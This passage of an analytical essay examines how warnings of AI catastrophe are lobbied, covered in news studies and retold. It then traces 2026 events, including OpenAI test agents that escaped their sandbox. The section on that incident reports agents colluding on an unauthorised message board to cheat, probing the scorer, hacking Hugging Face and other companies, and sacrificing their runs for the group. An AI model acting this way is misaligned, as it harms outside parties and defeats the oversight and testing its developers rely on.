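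California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to write, is a better test because it dealt specifically with catastrophic harm. It would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made developers liable for some disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it that September. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which became law.

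OpenAI's leader had signed a statement warning of extinction, but his company opposed one of the first serious attempts to regulate that risk. This suggests the company wanted freedom to act more than protection from rivals. It does not prove the warning was false or insincere. A company that fears both AI and its competitors might reject any rule that slows it down, and the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed gave much the same explanation for why companies would not pause. Anthropic and Musk are also hard to fit into a single industry strategy.

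Lobbying is weaker evidence on the accusation that the warnings are publicity. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, records that Musk called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2018 and put the chance of "annihilation" at 20% in February 2025. He made the first statement five years before he founded xAI, so he was not promoting that company then, though he could still profit from the fear later.

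Many people who warn of AI catastrophe have no company to promote. Hinton no longer works at Google, and Bengio and Russell are university professors. Staff who criticise AI companies as they resign are giving up their jobs. All of them may still care about research money, status or being proved right, but none of these depends on selling AI. People who dismiss the danger have interests too. When LeCun and Gomez did so, both worked for companies that were building AI and would have had to obey any new rules.

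Experts who do not work for AI companies also disagree. Russell and Bengio think people could lose control of AI, while Narayanan and Bender think that fear is misplaced. All four have spent their careers at universities. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve, how much control people will give it and whether engineers can correct its mistakes in time.

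## What news coverage does to the claims: content analyses

Most people will never read an open letter or a paper on AI safety. They learn about the dispute between researchers such as Russell and Narayanan from journalists, who choose which claims to report and how prominently. Content analysis measures those choices by sorting many texts into categories under fixed rules and counting the texts in each.

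Most AI news is not about danger. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors examined 30 studies. They found that coverage had grown sharply and that most of it judged AI favourably and treated it as an economic story.

### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. They used a program to label the semantic frames, or types of situation, in 49,120 sentences about AI. The word "warning", for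 example, evokes a frame with a speaker and a topic. They then counted the frames related to danger, deception, weapons and crime.

The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, while the share with at least one danger frame rose only from 37.7% to 44.8%. That works out to about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 380 after it. People who had always followed AI news would have noticed a somewhat darker tone, while people who only read general news would have had more than seven times as many chances to see AI and danger mentioned together.

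The later articles also mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times compared with 8.8, so there were more sentences in which a danger frame could appear. But danger frames also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, so the extra sentences do not explain the whole increase. The share of warning frames tripled. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, so it covers the reaction to the pause letter but only a day or so of news about the extinction statement.

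To find out what dangers reporters meant, two people read 400 sentences with a danger frame, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one person's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Readers who have heard of extinction may assume that a sentence mentioning unspecified "AI risks" is about extinction, even though it is not.

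### The share about catastrophe

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the clearest measure of how much coverage concerns catastrophe. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported at least one actual or possible harm, and to write a short summary of each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest into the same categories. One article could fall into several categories, so the categories' shares of articles add up to more than 100%.

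| Category | Share of articles reporting a harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election deception, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, harassment, weapons instructions |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control, nuclear war |
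| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, carbon emissions |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or about 7% of the articles about harms and 2.8% of all the articles about AI. Among the articles about harms, economic harms (including lost jobs) appeared in 25.3%, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, privacy problems in 13.6%, and discrimination and bias in 13.0%.

The existential category leaves out some catastrophic AI risks. For example, an article about a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon would count under content safety, although such a weapon could kill a great many people. A category that covered every threat to humanity would have a larger share.

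The sorting was also imperfect. The two researchers almost always agreed with each other, but GPT-4o matched their choices much less often and put about 15% of the test summaries in a plainly wrong category. The researchers reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases they had found. The 7.2% is therefore approximate, but even if the true share were twice as high, about six in seven articles on AI's harms would not have mentioned existential risk.

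Gaps in the sample are a bigger source of uncertainty. The researchers could download only 26% of the articles they wanted, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. The sample also ends in October 2024, before the incidents and warnings of 2026, so the share may be much higher now.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined 12,385 articles reporting harms in six countries over the same period. It used different categories, taken from a list of AI risks compiled at MIT, and GPT-4o applied these more accurately. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. This category covers both human extinction and ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to get around, so the figures don't show how many articles were about catastrophe.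 The two studies drew on the same news database, so their similar findings are not independent evidence.

### Country and politics

Emphasis varied by country and region. In the six-country study, social, economic and environmental harms, including inequality and effects on jobs, appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 25.1% of Israeli ones. In the 27-country study, existential risk made up 9.0% of the articles on harms in Europe and 6.7% in North America. Its share was lowest in Africa.

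Right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. In Australia and the rest of Oceania, the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but the sample included very few such articles. Allaham and colleagues studied 7,893 American articles and found that outlets also differed in what they reported under the same heading. In coverage of safety failures, left-leaning outlets described ChatGPT's crude safeguards, while right-leaning ones described AI wiping out humankind.

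Misuse of AI was the most common subject in right-leaning American outlets, appearing in 43.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 36.2% in left-leaning ones. Many of the right-leaning articles accused the government of using AI to promote left-wing ideas or suppress conservative speech. Left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud. Readers of either could therefore come to see misuse as a serious problem from almost opposite accounts of it.

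British headlines seem to have been less politically divided. Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023 by theme and, according to Allaham and colleagues, found no strong political polarisation. Headlines are worth studying separately because many people read nothing else, but they can be more alarming than the article, as in the BBC's 2014 report on Stephen Hawking.

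### Opinion pages and the argument over pace

Catastrophe may get more space on opinion pages than in the news. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces mainly about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Three researchers divided up the pieces and judged that 11 argued about long-term risk (hypothetical or existential dangers), 31 argued about short-term risk, and 32 made no central argument about risk. Long-term risk was the subject of 15% of all the pieces and 26% of those about risk. The paper reports no measure of agreement between the three researchers.

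Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. One mathematician was responsible for four of the 11. No politician, campaign group or computer scientist wrote any, although computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors overall. In a country the size of Sweden, a few persistent people can make much of the public argument about extinction. After ChatGPT appeared, pieces on short-term risk increased more than pieces on long-term risk.

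The fear of catastrophe can also influence articles that never mention it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. They identified topics with a program that tracks which words appear in similar contexts, then discussed those topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023).

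Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates, about whether developers should design AI's abilities from the top down or let them emerge from more computing power, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. A person who fears extinction and a person who fears unemployment can both want to slow down, so warnings of catastrophe may influence an article about the pace of AI without appearing in it. People who want to speed up have their own narrative, that AI's benefits far outweigh its minimal risks. *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (University of Stuttgart, 2024) lists this narrative alongside the existential one. Anthis and colleagues did not measure how much coverage each side received, so their study can't be used to adjust the 2.8% figure, but it does suggest that counting explicit mentions of catastrophe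 understates the idea's influence.

### What Korean readers took up

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, tested whether readers in South Korea also talk about a risk when journalists amplify it, treating the news and its readers' comments as two amplification stations. They used Naver, the country's largest news portal, to collect 56,468 articles on generative AI that 115 outlets published between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 comments, taking up to ten per article and choosing those with the most likes after subtracting dislikes.

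They first used a language model to group the text by topic. The largest news topics were business ones, including companies' adoption of AI, the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. The largest comment topics were short selling (betting that a share price will fall), smartphones, internet companies, the regulation of games and losses from cryptocurrencies. Many commenters apparently read AI news as investors. But the grouping was rough. The topic on cryptocurrency losses also contained a comment that compared ChatGPT to the film *The Terminator* and imagined machines keeping people as servants.

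Kim and Jung then compared the topics with 22 risks from earlier research. The program turned each topic and each risk's definition into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between each topic and each definition, which is higher when the two use more closely related language. They treated scores of 0.5 and above as meaningful. The table ranks risks by their highest score in the news and in the comments, beside the risks that the South Korean government's guidance emphasised.

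| Rank | Government guidance | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks of confidential information | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | False output, or hallucination | Misuse (0.558) | Disruption of industries (0.506) |
| 3 | Privacy | Disruption of industries (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Intellectual property | Governance (0.510) | Jobs (0.483) |
| 5 | Bias | Hallucination (0.508) | Leaks (0.482) |

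By this measure, journalists amplified cybersecurity most, followed by misuse and the disruption of industries. Commenters' top five also included misuse and disruption, but had jobs and leaks in place of cybersecurity and hallucination. The clearest examples of attenuation were privacy, intellectual property and bias, which were prominent in the government's guidance but outside the top five in both the news and the comments. Kim and Jung concluded that the news had only a limited influence on what readers discussed.

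The differences within the comments are too small to support strong conclusions. All five scores are within 0.025 of each other, and only misuse and disruption reach 0.5. Cybersecurity also ranks second in the comments when the ranking uses average scores across all topics instead of the highest scores, although every average is below 0.5. Its apparent disappearance may therefore result from the ranking method.

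The score also measures what a text is about, not how alarming it is. An article about a company that stopped hackers could score as high as one about a successful attack. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no objective measure of how much anyone had amplified a risk.

The 22 risks did not include extinction. The closest was governance, defined partly as problems with human control over AI's behaviour. It ranked fourth in the news and third in the comments. The study gives some evidence that readers do not simply repeat the concerns of the press, but it cannot show whether the Korean press amplified catastrophic risk.

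### AI compared with every other risk

The European Union's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. That total is hard to interpret without comparing it with coverage of other subjects in the same period, such as the war in Ukraine and the sharp rise in prices.

In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) compared coverage of different dangers by collecting risk news of every kind. Most studies of amplification search for a single danger and track the rise in articles about it, which can make any danger look exceptional. The researchers collected 271,854 articles published by 17 American outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "threat" or "harm". A program sorted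 the articles into topics, which the researchers grouped into seven areas. Domestic affairs made up 32% of the articles and health 17%, while technology and the environment made up 6% each.

They then looked for signal events. After removing seasonal patterns and long-term trends, they required at least two days of unusually heavy coverage within 30 days, with at least 15 articles about the event on each of those days. Only 14 events qualified in more than 20 years, including the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 did not qualify, although both caused considerable alarm. The only technology event was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Large thefts of personal data got steady attention instead of a sudden peak.

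COVID-19 also pushed other risks out of the news, which fits Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that public arenas have limited capacity. Coverage of AI could therefore fall because a war or epidemic begins, even if nobody has become less worried about AI.

The data end more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't be used to judge coverage of AI since then. A similar study today could measure what share of all risk news concerns an AI catastrophe, and whether the warnings of 2026 caused more than an ordinary rise in coverage. It would also need to count long-term growth, which Bryce and colleagues removed to find sudden peaks. Otherwise, it might miss a warning that became prominent gradually over several years.

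### Video platforms

Researchers know much less about video, where many people now get their news. Kim and Jung cite a study by Schwarz (2024) of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that emphasized threats to society more tended to get more views and comments. The study cannot show that the alarm attracted viewers, because every video in the sample was already popular and well-known channels may have chosen alarming subjects. If alarm did attract viewers, some of the selection that critics blame on editors would come from the audience and YouTube's recommendations.

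There is even less evidence about paid creators. No published content analysis appears to compare the videos that the Future of Life Institute pays for with those of unpaid creators.

### Do journalists favour extreme voices?

Critics including Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, accuse the press of favouring extreme voices. If they mean that extinction dominated AI news, the figures up to October 2024 contradict them. News outlets wrote about economic harms, including those to jobs, more than three times as often as extinction, and about privacy and discrimination nearly twice as often each. The 7.2% figure for extinction may include articles that mentioned it only to dismiss it, because GPT-4o listed the harms in an article without recording whether the writer believed in them.

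But a small share of coverage can give too much space to one side. A fair test would compare the views of the experts reporters quote with those of experts in general. If 2% of AI researchers thought a catastrophe plausible and 20% of those quoted in the news did, reporters would be over-representing that view, however few articles it appeared in. None of these studies made that comparison.

There is better evidence that reporters rely on a small number of people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and colleagues of 30 years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the media attention given to AI scholars. Experts from industry also appeared more often than those from universities. A few well-known people can therefore sway coverage, but they could be alarmed, dismissive or mainly interested in selling a product. Bruinsma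 and colleagues report that Dandurand and colleagues found, by contrast, that mainstream Canadian outlets avoided controversies about AI while the country promoted its AI industry.

The critics have a stronger case about tone, since warnings and vague threats became more common after ChatGPT appeared. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a brief item that hardly anyone reads, so catastrophe could receive a small share of the articles but a much larger share of the dramatic headlines. Nobody has yet measured that difference well enough to know whether it does.

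### Why coverage is not persuasion

None of these studies can show that the news persuaded anyone. They count what journalists published, usually without measuring who read it. People who already fear AI may seek out alarming articles, and events can affect coverage and opinion at the same time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, reporters wrote more about AI, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT themselves, and some may have become worried without reading any news.

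Coverage may influence which issues people consider important even if it does not change their opinions about them. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which the public came to see issues as more important after traditional news media covered them more. The effect did not appear for issues that received little coverage. Catastrophe made up under 3% of AI news, so it probably received too little coverage to have this effect from 2022 to 2024, except in weeks when an open letter made headlines.

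To find out whether a warning changes minds, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Hoes and Gilardi did this with accounts of existential risk.

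## The warnings of summer and autumn 2026, traced step by step

The published counts of AI news stop in October 2024, almost two years before some of the most widely read warnings. Between July and December 2026, a break-in by AI systems under test led to an outside investigation, an open letter, a resignation, an essay by the head of an AI company and a line in a senator's victory speech. Comparing the originals with the retellings shows what each person who passed the news on chose to keep.

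### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. An automatic scorer checked whether the agent had succeeded.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". Agents had escaped the test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out when it asked for some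 login credentials to be cancelled and learned that they no longer worked.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 agent transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over seven days, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began after one agent concluded that it could not solve its task honestly. Others mistakenly worried that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious, so they tried to find out how it worked. Learning how the scorer worked was also the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Some ended their own runs to gather information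 for the "collective". The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and METR took no payment for the investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in the full report that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but the scope OpenAI agreed to excluded the quality of its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in.

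OpenAI's own account became more serious over the summer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, said the company's models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend, had failed as much as security. The behaviour had first appeared in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of it and failed to act on them.

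Anthropic's model Claude also entered the systems of three real companies in one test, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has since documented more unauthorised actions online by models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Rebellion, accident or carelessness

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one people get.

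Others found the attack less sinister. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "was just completing a task". It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Willison called the attack accidental. The signs that OpenAI missed also support the simpler explanation that the company was careless.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. The argument for loss of control does not require a malicious machine. Nick Bostrom's paperclip maker harms people because they are in the way, and these agents attacked a company because its systems might help them pass a test. Lack of malice is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the incident. Carelessness is a better reason, since a company can build a stronger sandbox, but the agents still attacked targets that nobody had given them. They departed from the theory in one respect,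 because some gave up their own runs to help the others, while Bostrom expected systems with almost any goal to try to stay switched on.

The complaint that people mistook badly designed tests for rebellion fits Anthropic's case better. Digital Trends wrote that Claude "broke out" of a supposedly sealed environment, but Anadolu Agency, reporting Anthropic's disclosure in July, described the evaluations as misconfigured. If testers tell an agent to attack practice targets and accidentally leave a route to the internet open, it may hit a real company while following its instructions.

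OpenAI's agents were also running with reduced safeguards, and most were copies of an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how often the AI products people use would do the same.

### How much of the forecast has come true

The forecast of a catastrophe has three parts: capable agents will pursue their goals by harmful means, their developers will fail to notice or stop them in time, and the agents will be powerful enough to cause vast and lasting damage. In July, people observed the first part and, for several days, the second, but not the third. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites the attack as a reason to slow AI development but accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

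An incident like this should change someone's estimate of the danger only to the extent that they had doubted what it confirms. Suppose a person thought there was a 50% chance that capable agents would behave this way, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if they did. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the July attack makes the person certain about the behaviour, their estimate rises to 2%. Someone who had always expected such behaviour has little reason to change their estimate.

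The attack could also raise or lower the 2%. OpenAI missed the signs for weeks, which makes a later failure to stop dangerous agents look more likely. But it then let outsiders examine the transcripts and publish their findings, and developers who learn from this failure have a better chance of preventing larger ones.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

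Other journalists dropped the condition. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, although its next paragraph gave the actual request. The AI Daily Brief, a podcast newsletter, went further with its headline, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). People can want a way to slow AI development without wanting it slowed now. OpenAI, meanwhile, made the request sound less urgent. In its endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

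The AI Daily Brief lists the objections that followed, including regulatory capture (when an industry bends rules to its own advantage), virtue signalling and naivety about China. Critics also asked why companies wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Axios answered that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, no matter what its rivals do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. This explains why employees turned to the government, but a company can watch its own agents more closely without its rivals' agreement.

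Unlike most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, the 2026 signatories worked for the companies they wanted to stop. They included Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They probably knew more about unreleased systems, but they worked for a handful of employers and heard many of the same arguments, so their 1,200 signatures represent far fewer than 1,200 independent judgments.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

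Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and joined Anthropic only in July, according to TechSpot (2026). He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his best-known claim, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

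Coxon was describing what AI developers believe, and his colleagues confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. These replies are strong evidence of what people at Anthropic think but weaker evidence that they are right, because the posts that news outlets quoted did not explain how anyone had reached an estimate.

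Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but published them because insiders have seen models that the public has not, and because it thought Congress should know what AI developers fear. Those reasons justified reporting the 10% figure, but not relying on it.

Some retellings changed the facts. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, wrongly called Coxon a safety researcher and attributed to him a later date than the one he gave, apparently by adding Hubinger's ten years to 2026. In October, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) focused on Hubinger's estimate and said the resignation came days before it, though they were only hours apart. The computer scientist Cal Newport presented the fear as a threat in the title of his post, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is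 Not Okay*.

Other outlets toned the story down or added context. PBS's headline, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), did not mention extinction. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* pointed out that Hubinger was speaking for himself and that Coxon was worried about future systems, not today's chatbots.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the resignation is titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anyone who used the number of entries to measure the harm AI has done would therefore be counting a warning as harm.

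### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A day later, Forlini (2026) put the figure above 150 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. These figures don't measure how many people read the posts, since a post can count as viewed when somebody scrolls past it, but this limitation applies to all three.

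Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations on grounds of conscience among the events that most alarm the public. Leike and Sharma also criticised their employers as they left, but their warnings did not spread this far, so such a resignation was not enough on its own.

Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon had a more receptive audience. In February and March 2026, many Americans had turned against data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. He also considers an availability cascade, which may start for a trivial reason and, as he says, can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

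Other possible causes are that senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon in public, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked real companies two months earlier. Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-minded company, had also mostly escaped such rebukes (Fortune, 2026). One warning that spread and a few that did not are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. For Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the post was a chance to repeat earlier demands. Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist,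 had signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it was safe.

### Amodei's essay

Forlini complained that Coxon left people anxious and unsure what to do. In Joel Best's terms, Coxon's claim had grounds but lacked a clear conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, provided one on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he argued that companies should improve AI more slowly.

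Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

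Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. None of the steps involved halting progress. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal to pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time, and he compared studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria.

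The botnet forecast is easier to test than Hubinger's estimate because the forecast period ends in September 2027. But Amodei expects the danger only if agents become more capable without behaving better, so if it doesn't occur by then, that could mean either that he was wrong or that companies had fixed the problem.

The press reported the message fairly accurately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* kept his point that pacing is not a halt, though it called the Hugging Face attack an "experiment", as if someone had intended it. Sam Altman said he agreed, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", although later that month he signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with several companies. China responded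 that Amodei was using a "Cold War playbook". Both governments discussed the safety proposal mainly as a matter of rivalry between countries.

### The pauses as a signal

AI companies also paused some of their own work. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some riskier training and outside cybersecurity tests. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites.

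A company that pauses loses time to its rivals, so critics cannot dismiss the pause as just talk. A pause can also alarm people by suggesting that something has gone badly wrong, and journalists then report it as a new event. Kasperson and colleagues described this kind of ripple effect.

OpenAI's pauses were a weaker signal than the biologists' pause of 1974, which a whole field followed. OpenAI stopped only its own work and decided for itself when to resume. Still, the pauses went further than anything a leading company had announced after the 2023 letter.

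### The objection that companies are selling fear

Anthropic was preparing to go public while Amodei warned about the technology it makes. Axios reports that critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their value and to invite rules that favour established firms. A post on Dossier accuses Amodei of panicking people about his own product and asks why companies keep building if the dangers are grave. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball adds that the industry itself imposed the story of extinction.

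Ball is right that working at an AI company doesn't enable someone to foresee the future, but the story is older than the AI industry, and people with no AI company to promote tell it too.

Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, and told Axios that he no longer gained anything by raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he meant what he said. Hubinger still worked there, but "we do not yet have a plan" would be an unusual thing to say to promote the company.

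On regulatory capture, Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put the most advanced AI companies, including itself, at a disadvantage, according to Fortune (2026). His proposals in November partly support this claim. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Still, a proposal places little burden on Anthropic until it becomes law, and rules that Anthropic already follows would require more change from its rivals.

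Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The warnings clearly hadn't frightened investors away, but nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without them. The price also doesn't show that investors think extinction unlikely because, as the column points out, shareholders profit if the fears are overblown, and money no longer matters if the fears are right.

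### From the midterm elections to December

No one appears to have published a month-by-month count of AI coverage for this autumn, so the evidence on whether attention lasted is indirect. The best public test was the US congressional election on 3 November.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres influenced key races as Democrats won control of Congress. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* calls such measures the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. It adds that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills. Daily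 Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll showing that AI mattered to many voters, but its figure combines AI and data centres.

The results of the two main AI funding groups are hard to interpret. Public First, which Anthropic partly funded and which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed for Congress won. Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. But many of its candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not show that voters preferred its message. The group that spent more on a race did not always win it. In June, the New York legislator Alex Bores lost a primary in which Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

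Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, did mention catastrophe in his victory speech. He said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that the AI they are creating risks human extinction, making the warning part of a complaint about the people who gave it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes a wider campaign against technology companies and their donors, in which a leading progressive promised to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives" from AI billionaires. Eight weeks after Coxon resigned, AI was still an important political subject, but candidates talked more about data centres and corporate power than about extinction.

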